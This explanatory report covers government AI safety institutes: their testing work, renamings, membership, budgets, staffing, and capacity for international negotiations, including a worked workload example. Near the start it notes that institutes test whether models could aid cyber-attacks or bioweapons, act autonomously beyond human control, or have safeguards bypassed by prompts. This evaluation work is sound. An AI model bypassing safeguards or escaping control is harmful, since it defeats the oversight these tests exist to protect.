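# Staffing and capacity of AI safety institutes for international negotiations

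## What are AI safety institutes, and which international talks concern them?

AI safety institutes are small government or government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Others followed, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network that compares testing methods. The institutes' daily work is technical. Staff obtain a new model, often before its release, and test whether it would help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold.

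Governments now also want the institutes' help with international talks. Countries that write international standards for AI, or negotiate over its dangers, need people who know what a test can and can't establish, and the institutes are an obvious place to look for them. This has brought bodies that governments built to run tests close to negotiations. An institute may test well and still lack the staff, expertise or official position for that role.

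### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), an early attempt to define these institutes, treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as the "first wave" and lists what they had in common. Each was part of government, had technical experts at its core, worked only on the safety of advanced AI (leaving the rest of AI policy to other agencies) and had no regulatory powers. Such an institute can't fine a company or block a release. It sees unreleased models because companies agree to show them, perhaps partly out of concern about what governments might do if they refused.

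Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes' lack of powers was an advantage because it kept them nimble and spared them political trouble. The US body has since run into political trouble anyway. In April 2026, the White House removed its newly chosen head within days.

The same study names three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Testing feeds all of them.

The institutes' research has mostly consisted of designing and running tests. By 2024 the UK institute had examined whether models could assist cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. It had also examined how easily users could bypass the models' safeguards with prompts. It released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Japan's institute, by contrast, announced that it would do no research and development of its own and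 planned to draw on its partners' tests.

Araujo and colleagues divide standards work into two stages. Developing a standard means finding out which practices work and writing them down as guidelines. Setting a standard means turning those guidelines into rules, which are often enforceable. Most institutes only help develop standards. In 2024 the UK left setting them to a separate AI Standards Hub under the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. The US institute had larger ambitions because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and standards, which already had a plan for influencing AI standards abroad.

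Cooperation covers work with companies, academics and other governments. The institutes signed partnerships with one another and supplied much of the news at a series of AI summits. The British institute also produced an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Cooperation is the function closest to negotiation, though most of it so far has been experts exchanging methods.

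It is not always clear which bodies count as AI safety institutes. The EU's AI Office is a regulator because it enforces the AI Act, but it also represents the EU among the institutes. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. In a July 2026 commentary, the Atlantic Council also counted independent research organisations and university partnerships as institutes. Only government-backed institutes matter for talks between governments, whatever they are called.

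### Foundings and changes of name

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, when the United States announced its own institute. Japan set one up in February 2024.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and said they intended to promote international standards, according to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government announced the agreement that day as a commitment to launch a network, which may be why Araujo and colleagues date the Network's launch to the summit. The Network was founded six months later.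 NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* records its first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as chair.

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but have no separate membership, and Kenya joined without having signed. The same ten members appear in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of a meeting in July 2026.

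Then the names began to change, and the word "safety" dropped out of all of them.

The UK was the first to rename its AI safety institute. On 14 February 2025, the government announced the new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the work would not change.

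The United States followed on 3 June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department described the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

The Network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, announced the UK's new role as Network Coordinator.

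The US centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact date is unclear. The centre's assessment of a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026 still has the old name in its title, while CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the new one on 12 October. On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said the centre had gone by the old name "until recently". The name probably changed because President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware covered in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

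In London, this may be little more than branding, since the AI Security Institute still describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The larger change there is in which department runs the institute. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would take over the institute from the science and technology department, which the government was breaking up.

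The American change is more substantial, at least on paper. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still includes testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it also includes representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Before the centre took its latest name, a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) already listed shaping the international environment in favour of US AI among its focus areas. A testing body can promote its government's interests abroad and still report results honestly, but foreign counterparts have reason to wonder which of the two jobs it is doing when they deal with it.

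### Five kinds of talks

International work on AI takes place in many forums. The most useful way to sort them is by how they reach decisions, because a forum's procedure determines what a small institute would need to bring.

The Network is the only forum that governments built around the institutes. Its members send technical experts, who compare methods and draft shared guidance. According to NIST, all ten founding members agreed on a joint mission statement and left the details of governance for later discussion. The founding announcement contains no voting rule. In practice, the Network seems to decide by consensus, and its guidance is not binding.

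The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write formal AI standards in a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Experts debate a draft until they have dealt with most objections, and then the national members vote. Each member has one vote, and the draft needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members to pass. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC also work through national members, but give larger countries' votes more weight.

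Standards are voluntary in principle, but in the EU they come close to law, because a company that follows the "harmonised" standards written to support the AI Act can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. When the institutes were less than a year old, Araujo and colleagues expected them to add speed and expertise to standard-setting, which is slow because it has to be open to many parties.

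The main example of treaty talks is the negotiation of the convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Government delegations negotiated the text line by line, looking for wording that all of them could accept. The organisation's ministerial committee then adopted it, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Much of the argument in such talks is legal. A testing expert can explain whether an obligation is technically feasible, but it takes a lawyer or a diplomat to say whether the government can accept the wording.

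The United Nations has two processes that deal with AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a discussion open to all member states. It produces summaries and political signals but no binding rules. The General Assembly takes the UN's formal decisions on AI. Every state has one vote there, though delegations usually try to agree on a text without a vote. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that China wanted international cooperation on AI to run primarily through the UN, where developing countries also have a say. An institute that works only with the Network's ten members therefore misses a large part of the international discussion on AI.

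The other process is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its members assess evidence and write reports, but leave policy decisions to governments. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, independently of any government, company or institution, the Slovak news agency SITA reported in *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. An institute therefore can't send a delegate, but it can publish work for the panel to read or hope that some members know its work. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that the UK institute produced, was among the nominees.

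In bilateral talks, two governments negotiate directly, and either can stop the process. At the political level, as in the dialogue between the United States and China, leaders and their close advisers decide what to discuss, and the result may be a joint statement or just a channel of communication. At the technical level, the institutes have dealt with each other directly. The UK and Canada formed a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, and the US institute and the EU's AI Office opened a technical dialogue that July. A few skilled staff can accomplish a lot in these technical talks because there are only two parties and the staff know the subject.

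### Capacity and standing

An institute may be at a disadvantage in these talks because it lacks capacity or because it lacks standing, and the two problems need different remedies. Capacity is the staff, money, expertise and access to AI models that an institute can put into a negotiation. Standing is its recognised authority to speak, vote or commit in one.

An AI safety institute can have the capacity to contribute to international talks but no standing in them. It might employ thirty excellent testers, for example, while its country's vote on an ISO draft belongs to the national standards body. A small state at the UN can have the opposite problem, with a full vote in the General Assembly but nobody at home who could understand a report on a model's capabilities or go to Geneva to discuss it. Hiring ten testers might help the small state considerably, but it would not give the institute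 a vote.

Something like the first case has already happened inside the US government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 commentary, describes CAISI as home to some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration forced the model offline, and its head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Yet the findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, and no federal agency or AI company is legally required to listen to CAISI. The evidence is journalism, partly from unnamed sources, and the dispute was domestic. Still, if good testers can have so little influence on their own government, there is no reason to assume that their expertise alone will influence other governments.

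The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer credits it with more influence across government. One reason may be that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Such influence depends on who holds the post and does not give the institute a vote on standards or treaties.

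## How many people and how much money do the institutes have?

The UK institute has about 200 staff and a budget of roughly £66 million a year. The US centre gets $10 million a year from Congress and probably has fewer than 70 staff. Most of the available figures for the Network's other eight members are set-up grants and multi-year totals from 2024 or 2025, which are a poor guide to current staff numbers.

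The most important number for international talks is how many people at an institute spend their time on them, and that number is smaller than any of these figures. Only a few such posts are documented, even for the UK and the US.

### The British and American figures

The UK's AI Security Institute has "approximately 200 staff", more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. A month earlier, The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, probably counting only the technical staff. That count would understate the institute's capacity for international work because it would omit the policy staff, who are more likely than testers to brief negotiators or attend negotiations.

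Some sources also give outdated numbers. One page of the AI Security Institute's website still listed "over 30 technical staff" next to news from February 2026, and the blog hey.paris gave the same figure in an article about Australia's plans. The technical team is three times that size.

On another page, the AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* assigned the institute £240 million for the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, an average of £60 million a year. This allocation covers only research and development, and other departmental spending might explain the difference. The yearly amounts may also vary.

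The UK government has pledged a further £120 million for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, published in October 2026. *Budget Bytes*, from the industry association techUK, lists the same sum among the measures in the autumn budget. Neither source gives the period over which the money will be spent. Spread over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would add £40 million a year and raise the institute's annual budget above £100 million. If the government spent it all in one year, the budget would nearly triple for that year and then fall back.

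The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that the centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund, which it is spending over two years. That makes about $15 million for 2026. The loan is a weak basis for permanent posts because it runs out after two years. The bill now before Congress would set the regular budget at $20 million.

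The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American figure. The two outlets probably agreed on the facts but differed over whether to count the loan and which British figure to use. At the exchange rate that The New York Times used in May 2026, £60 million is $80 million, or eight times $10 million. The British institute's own figure of £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million.

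None of these reports gives an official headcount for the US centre. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times the centre's staff. The centre would have had at most 66 people if that comparison used the UK institute's 200 people in London, or at most 33 if it used only the 100 technical staff. Both figures are inferred from a journalist's ratio, and the centre has lost people since.

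### The other eight members

Most of this section comes from the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank brief based on desk research and interviews. The brief is two years old, and its main comparison omits Australia, Canada and South Korea because their governments had announced few details at the time.

The brief puts Canada's budget at C$50 million over the five years from 2024 to 2029. It puts the set-up money for the EU's AI Office at €46.5 million, which the European Commission moved from existing budgets. Singapore's figure is a S$50 million grant from 2022 to the research centre that later took on the role of an institute. Nobody outside seems to have known in 2024 how much of that grant was left. The brief marks the funding of the Japanese and French bodies as "unclear".

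The Australian government announced an institute with A$29.9 million in funding on 25 November 2025, according to the blog hey.paris, and planned to open it in early 2026. The blog doesn't give the number of years the money has to cover.

It is unclear whether Kenya has an institute. The New York Times names seven countries that have formed bodies similar to the British one, and Kenya isn't among them. Kenya is also missing from a similar list in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a policy database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. This is weak evidence, because both lists have gaps. The newspaper omits South Korea, for example, which the OECD includes. But a government can join the Network without having an institute, and Kenya may have done so.

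The newspaper's list also includes India and China, which are outside the Network. It has no staff or budget figures for either.

In the table below, a dash means that the sources in the last column contain no figure, though the government may well have published one elsewhere. The single entry for international staff refers to a post that the US Department of Commerce announced in April 2024 in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

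| Member | Host | Total staff | Technical staff | Money | International staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Science department, with a move to the Cabinet Office announced in July 2026 | About 200 (June 2026) | Over 100 (June 2026) | £66m a year | — | AI Security Institute (staff); AI Security Institute (money) |
| United States | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | Under 70 (inferred, July 2026) | — | $10m a year, plus about $5m from a loan (2026) | 1 post (2024) | FedScoop; Transformer; US Department of Commerce |
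| European Union | European Commission | — | — | €46.5m to set up (2024) | — | Centre for Future Generations |
| Canada | — | — | — | C$50m over five years (2024–29) | — | Centre for Future Generations |
| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | — | — | S$50m to set up (2022) | — | Centre for Future Generations |
| Australia | — | — | — | A$29.9m, period unclear (2025) | — | hey.paris |
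| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | — | — | Unclear (2024) | — | Centre for Future Generations |
| France | Inria, a computing research institute, and LNE, a measurement laboratory | — | — | Unclear (2024) | — | Centre for Future Generations |
| South Korea | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Kenya | No institute confirmed | — | — | — | — | — |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

It would be a mistake to rank the institutes by the money column. The entries cover different periods and pay for different things.

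The Centre for Future Generations itself made this mistake when it contrasted the UK's £100 million, an initial investment, with the US centre's $10 million, a yearly budget, which made the gap look larger than it was. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint in September 2026, credited the UK institute with £240 million from the government "and an annual budget of about £66 million", as if these were separate sums. The £240 million is almost certainly the multi-year total of the same funding. The New York Times reported £360 million in backing without giving a period. That figure can't be the £240 million plus the £120 million from the autumn budget, although they add up to the same amount, because the newspaper printed it five months before the government announced the extra money.

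Canada's C$50 million over five years comes to C$10 million a year, which is less than the US centre's $10 million because the Canadian dollar is worth less. Canada's institute has even less for its own staff and tests if the same money also pays outside researchers, but the brief has no breakdown of the sum.

The UK institute's £240 million comes to £60 million a year over four years. Its job advertisement also lists the Alignment Project, a grant programme that has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams. If the institute pays all of this from the £240 million, it has about £213 million left for everything else, or about £53 million a year. If it had to pay the whole £27 million in a single £66 million year, it would have only £39 million left that year. The actual amount depends on when the grants are paid and whether other funders contribute, and the advertisement doesn't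 cover either. The grants may produce good research, but the recipients don't work for the institute, and it can't send them to international negotiations.

The UK institute's £66 million in funding, on the other hand, understates its resources, because it separately lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. An institute that has to rent its computers would need a larger budget to run the same tests.

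An institute's headcount can't be worked out from its budget. The UK institute's £66 million comes to £330,000 for each of its 200 staff, but according to The New York Times, nobody below the senior leaders earns more than £145,000. Even if everyone earned that much, basic pay would account for less than half of the budget. An institute that spent nearly all its money on salaries would employ far more people per million pounds.

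Headcounts can also be unreliable. Civil servants can join the UK institute on loan from other departments, and staff from some other public bodies can join on secondment, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, another job advertisement from 2026. Both organisations might count such a person, or neither might. Both countries also recruit technical experts for what The New York Times and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios have each called a "tour of duty", so a total can go out of date within months.

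It has become hard to tell who belongs to the US centre. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head and that the director of NIST was running it alongside his main job. In October the White House was planning to bring over three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to a report in The Information carried by CNA. If they move, they might stay on the centre's payroll while working mainly for someone else.

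Some NIST staff outside the centre also work on AI. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has a separate AI programme and works on testing and standards. In 2026 the laboratory had 289 staff after losing about 89 in a year, CyberScoop reported, while NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office. Most of the laboratory's staff work on other things and shouldn't be counted as capacity for AI talks, but some of those who remain could presumably help with international standards, so leaving them all out probably understates what the US could send.

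Staff totals are most misleading for the EU's AI Office, because it is also a regulator and most of its staff work outside its safety institute role. The Centre for Future Generations found that the office still had no chief scientist and no head of its AI safety unit more than three months after its launch in 2024. Other institutes would most have wanted to talk to the people in those two posts, and a staff total would not have shown that the posts were vacant.

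### Who works on international talks?

The UK institute has two equal leaders, a chief research officer in charge of the science and a director in charge of policy, national security and operations. The director is the institute's most senior person for international work, and decides what the UK wants from international cooperation on AI safety and represents the country in dealings with other governments. But the director also advises ministers, works with the intelligence agencies and runs much of a 200-person organisation. In June 2026 the government was still looking for a permanent director, and Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director.

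Much of the negotiating seems to happen outside the institutes. In May 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had an "AI International Team", which led British policy on AI abroad, including on the UK institute's subjects. The department's job advertisement *International AI Senior Policy Advisor* shows how much one member of the team had to cover. The successful candidate would manage relations with the Americas, above all the United States and Canada, negotiate for the UK in the G7's digital track, including "line by line text negotiations", and cover regulation. One lower-ranking official would help with this work.

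Two people therefore cover a set of tasks that includes relations with the UK's most important partner in AI. Colleagues on the team cover other regions and forums, but the advertisement doesn't give their number. The post is the clearest documented case of a negotiator whose remit includes the institute's work, but it was outside the institute. The international team may not follow the institute to the Cabinet Office, in which case the testers and the negotiators will work for different ministers.

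A few other posts at the institute have an international side. In an undated advertisement, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, sought a senior policy adviser for the international scientific report on AI risks. That job was limited to one publication, and a negotiator would need rather different skills. The institute's strategy team had nine people in early 2026, but its advertised work was mostly for ministers and Parliament in London, so not all nine should be counted as international staff.

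Job titles probably miss much of the institute's international work. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, though her title doesn't suggest diplomacy. Australia opened its own institute the following year. The OECD's entry lists the forums to which the institute contributes, including the Network, the OECD itself, the G7 and G20, and the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. Researchers presumably do much of this work between tests. The entry doesn't give the hours they spend on it, which would be a better measure of capacity than the number of people with "international" in their titles.

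The United States once had a dedicated head of international engagement at what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department named Mark Latonero to the post in April 2024, one of five leadership appointments it announced together. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) reports that he had been deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office. His NIST staff page, *Mark Latonero (Fed)*, describes the job as leading international collaboration on guidance, testing and standards, and expanding partnerships with foreign counterparts.

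It is unclear whether that post still exists. The staff page is undated and uses the name the institute had before June 2025, so it may be out of date. The centre's official tasks still include representing American interests abroad. If the post is gone, that work would fall to the centre's remaining leaders, while the acting director is also running NIST and three senior officials may be leaving for the White House.

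## How many people does it take to follow a negotiation?

Whether a few international staff are enough depends on the meetings they have to cover. Three people could easily manage a dialogue that meets twice a year, but they would struggle to follow a standards committee with eleven working groups.

One limit is the number of sessions held at the same time. If *p* sessions run at once, a delegation of fewer than *p* people has to miss at least one, no matter how free its delegates are for the rest of the year.

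The other is the yearly load, meaning the working time that a team's meetings take up over a year. A simple formula gives it in person-days:

tracks × meetings per track × days per meeting × people sent × (1 + days of preparation and follow-up per day in the room)

A track is one strand of talks that the team follows, such as a treaty or a working group. The 1 in the brackets is the day spent at the talks, and the rest is time spent reading drafts, agreeing a position with other departments and reporting back.

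A team can have plenty of spare days in the year and still have too few people for a week in which three meetings coincide. It can also run out of days even if its meetings never clash.

### Where the figure of 15 delegates comes from

The difficulty of covering simultaneous meetings is easiest to see at the annual UN climate summits, where many meetings run in parallel. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, estimated that a country needs around 15 delegates to participate fully. They defined this as having at least one person in every relevant meeting, formal or informal, while also attending some side events, dealing with the press and civil society, and letting delegates get some rest.

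Klöck and colleagues based their number on what negotiators and observers had reported in earlier research, not on a calculation from these four requirements. In a survey of negotiators from small island states, 41% thought their country should send four or five people, and another 34.5% said six to ten. A negotiator from one of the least developed countries called ten the minimum. The highest figure came from a report on negotiating capacity, which described delegations of around 17 as "seriously stretched". Klöck and colleagues settled on 15 and placed it at the lower end of what might be sufficient.

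The estimate of fifteen people may be too low even for the talks it describes. At the 2014 summit, one researcher counted at least 17 meetings going on at once, not including closed ones. Fifteen people can't cover 17 meetings at once, let alone take turns sleeping when the final session overruns by more than 40 hours, as it did in 2019. Fifteen would be enough only if a delegation could skip some meetings as irrelevant to its country.

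Many countries send fewer people than this. Over the eight summits from 2015 to 2023, 31 countries averaged fewer than 15 delegates, and 105 countries, more than half of the total, sent 15 or fewer at least once. At the 2023 summit in Dubai, only 16 countries did. That may reflect the growth of the summits more than better access for small countries, since the average delegation grew from six or seven people in the late 1990s to 61 in the years since 2015. Delegation sizes still varied widely a year later, when Nicaragua sent two people and Brazil 649, according to Klöck and colleagues' summary of their study.

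Klöck and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the measure. They call any such threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and shortly before the Dubai summit they had written in a blog post that nobody could say how large a delegation would be sufficient. The official lists they counted from include security staff, campaigners and company representatives, who don't negotiate. Delegation sizes also vary from year to year. Rwanda's averaged 60 but ranged from 11 to 191. A few experienced people can achieve a lot, and a government may send a small delegation because it isn't interested. Countries also negotiate in coalitions, which share the work but commit each member to a compromise position.

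So 15 is a rough figure for climate summits, and it would be a mistake to apply it to AI talks, most of which have far fewer parallel sessions. A government can still use the same method, which is to count those sessions, decide which ones it can miss, and send enough people for the rest.

### From proposal to published standard

With formal standards, the yearly load is usually the bigger problem. ISO and IEC have just changed their procedure. On 5 October 2026 a single rulebook replaced the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and their joint committee had used, as ISO (2026) told its members in a circular that May. Under the new rules, a standard usually goes through five steps:

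1. The committee's national members vote on whether to start the project. They have 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the vote.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. Every project now has to belong to a working group.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft. The chair can skip this round without asking the committee.
4. National members vote on a revised draft and send comments with their votes.
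5. They vote once more on the final text, within six weeks.

The vote on the revised draft lasts 12 weeks, judging by a sister subcommittee's draft on metadata (ISO/IEC, 2024). To pass, the draft needs a two-thirds majority among participating members and, according to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2026), approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. The three votes take at most 30 weeks in total. The rest of the time is spent drafting and working through comments, so a country that only votes misses most of the work.

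Under the new rules, a negative vote counts only if technical comments come with it. A member with nobody who has read the draft closely can support it or abstain, but may not be able to cast a negative vote that counts.

The rules also set deadlines. A project faces automatic cancellation if it hasn't reached the vote on the revised draft within 30 months or the final vote within 36 months. The head office can grant an international standard one extension of up to 12 months, according to extracts that Japan's standards organisations published from the new rulebook (JISC/JSA, 2026). A small team will have to follow each project for fewer years, but the experts may hold more meetings in each of those years to finish on time.

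Past standards projects give an idea of how long an expert has to stay involved. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, agreed in April 2022 to put a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems to a vote, according to the meeting history from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The standard came out 37 months later, in May 2025. A standard for bodies that audit AI management took 33 months. A document on making AI systems explainable took almost five years, from October 2020 to September 2025, and would probably have missed the new deadline. An expert who joins an institute for a short "tour of duty" could easily leave before the standard they worked on comes out.

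ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 61 such projects under way in September 2025, spread over five working groups and six joint groups with other committees. In the previous year the subcommittee had started 17 projects and published eight documents. It had 49 voting members, 26 observer members and more than 800 experts.

About 250 people attend each SC 42 plenary meeting, half of them remotely. Even if all of them came from the 75 national members, that would be only three or four per country, too few to cover eleven groups at once. It isn't clear how often the groups meet at the same time, but the business plan lists "call fatigue / overlap" among the challenges that come with the committee's growth. SC 42 has also surveyed its members about what they find difficult.

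An AI safety institute has no reason to follow all 61 projects. It can probably leave the groups on health, finance and language processing to others. The obvious group to join is the one on testing AI systems. That group alone is a long commitment, because it plans at least seven parts of a single series, some more than five years away. New projects on reporting AI incidents and on the risks of generative AI are also relevant to the institutes' work.

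*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) called the institutes' involvement in standard-setting "fairly limited". The process is slow, which is a burden for small teams because each delay keeps an expert occupied for longer.

The work also continues after a standard comes out. Committees have typically revised their standards every five years. From May 2027, each document will instead have a "stability date", and the committee will have to decide before that date whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. ISO expects this to require more continuous monitoring.

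### Treaty sessions

Treaty talks don't follow a standard timetable like this, and their workload is harder to estimate. Delegations negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention line by line, which makes attendance more important than it is for a standard. A country that misses a working group meeting on a standard can still send written comments when the draft goes out to members. In line-by-line talks, the other delegations may settle a sentence before the absent one has read it, and they will probably be reluctant to reopen it.

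A treaty needs both legal and technical expertise. Suppose a government sent a lawyer and a testing expert to four four-day sessions a year, and each spent three days on preparation and follow-up for every day in the room. That would take 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 128 person-days a year. These figures are assumptions and don't reflect the convention's actual calendar, but they suggest that a single treaty could take up more than half of one person's working year.

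### An illustrative year for three people

The following example is purely illustrative. It doesn't describe any real institute.

A hypothetical institute with three international staff would have 660 person-days a year if each worked 220 days, which is about 260 weekdays minus 40 for leave, public holidays and illness. Suppose they follow five tracks, such as the Network, a standards group, a treaty, a UN process and a bilateral dialogue. Each track has four four-day meetings a year, and the institute sends two people to each. If each person needs three days of preparation and follow-up for every day in the room, each meeting day takes four days of work per person. The total load is 5 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 640 person-days.

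The team can just about manage this, with 20 days left between its three members for everything else, including training and urgent questions from ministers. If the government then asks it to follow a sixth track, the load rises to 768 days and the team is 108 days short, or about half of one person's working year. The table shows what happens if one of the other assumptions changes instead.

| Change to the example | Person-days needed | Compared with 660 available |
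|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 20 spare |
| Six tracks | 768 | 108 short |
| Two days of preparation and follow-up per day in the room | 480 | 180 spare |
| Four days of preparation and follow-up per day in the room | 800 | 140 short |
| One person sent to each meeting | 320 | 340 spare |
| Two people sent, who split the preparation between them | 400 | 260 spare |

The assumption about preparation matters most. Doubling any of the other four factors would double the total, but preparation and follow-up account for 480 of the 640 days and are the hardest part to estimate. Unlike a meeting's dates, the time a delegate spends reading drafts beforehand is not public. Three days may be far too many for a dialogue at which each country reads out a statement, and too few for a standard with hundreds of comments to address.

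The formula also assumes that two delegates need twice as much preparation as one. If they split the reading, the load drops to 400 days and they can easily cover a sixth track. But the example leaves out the testers. When someone in the room asks whether a proposed test would catch a dangerous model, a colleague at home may need a week to find out.

Sending one person to each meeting may be the easiest way to save resources, but the institute then has to choose between the policy adviser and the technical expert, because few people are good at both jobs.

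A team can have enough working days for its meetings and still hit the simultaneity limit. This team sends two people to each meeting, so it needs four when two meetings fall in the same week, but it has only three. If each track spreads its four meetings at random over 44 working weeks, never holding two of its own in the same week, the chance of a year without a clash between tracks is only about 1%. The real odds should be better, because organisers try to avoid one another's dates. But a team that has planned for 640 days out of 660 should still expect to send one person instead of two occasionally.

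### What remote attendance changes

Attending remotely saves travel time, but staff still have to read the drafts and prepare the government's position. If each delegate to a four-day meeting travels for one day each way, and this is included in the three days of preparation and follow-up for each meeting day, then attending remotely saves half a day per meeting day. This reduces the load of the five tracks from 640 to 560 person-days. The saving is useful but not quite enough to add a sixth track, which would bring the total to 672.

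Online meetings can also take longer. SC 42's plenaries lasted five days in Tokyo in 2019 and in Berlin in 2023, but those held online in between because of the pandemic were spread over eight to eleven weekdays, according to the dates in the meeting history. The daily sessions may have been shorter, which would leave delegates time for other work, but someone who has been on a call until midnight may not get much done the next morning. If each day of meetings took up two working days as a result, the example would need 720 person-days even without travel, which is more than the team has.

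Remote access helps more with scheduling clashes, at least for a larger institute. An expert in London can join one session of a meeting in Seoul when their subject comes up, without giving up a week, and several colleagues can cover parallel sessions even if the institute could never have paid for them all to travel. It helps a team of three less, because the same person still can't follow two discussions at once. Klöck and colleagues also warn that online meetings create their own difficulties for smaller and poorer countries.

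An institute also cannot count on joining meetings remotely. Under the new ISO and IEC rules, meetings are either face-to-face or virtual. Organisers of face-to-face meetings should offer remote access, but only on a "best-effort basis" where cost or local conditions make it difficult, and they normally expect participants to come in person. For virtual meetings, the rules advise against sessions between midnight and five in the morning local time and require organisers to take time zones into account, so that the inconvenience is shared. When members from Europe, Asia and the Americas join the same call, some will still have to attend very early or very late.

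## Why are the institutes short of people, money and access?

AI companies pay experts far more than governments do, and government hiring is slow. In the United States, political turnover and annual budgets from Congress make the shortages worse. More money would narrow the pay gap and relieve overworked testers. It would help much less with hiring rules or changes of leadership, and it wouldn't guarantee access to the newest models, which American companies and the US government control.

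Nearly all the documented cases come from Washington, London and Brussels. The smaller institutes may have different problems.

### Pay

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares yearly base pay at the EU's AI Office, the UK institute, METR (an independent organisation that tests AI models) and the European offices of leading AI companies. The table gives the paper's figures in thousands of US dollars. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

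| Employer | Senior technical staff | Policy staff | Legal staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52–109 | 52–109 | 52–109 |
| UK institute | 126–175 | 49–74 | 58–101 |
| METR | 200–340 | — | — |
| AI companies, European offices | 241–422 | 199–290 | 199–290 |

The UK institute's highest technical salary is $66,000 below the bottom of the companies' range. Some company jobs pay more than $724,000, and employees often receive shares as well. The AI Office's best-paid technical staff earn less than the UK institute's lowest technical salary.

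The company figures are the least certain because they come from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. The figures for the two public bodies come from official pay scales and job pages. Still, reporting errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

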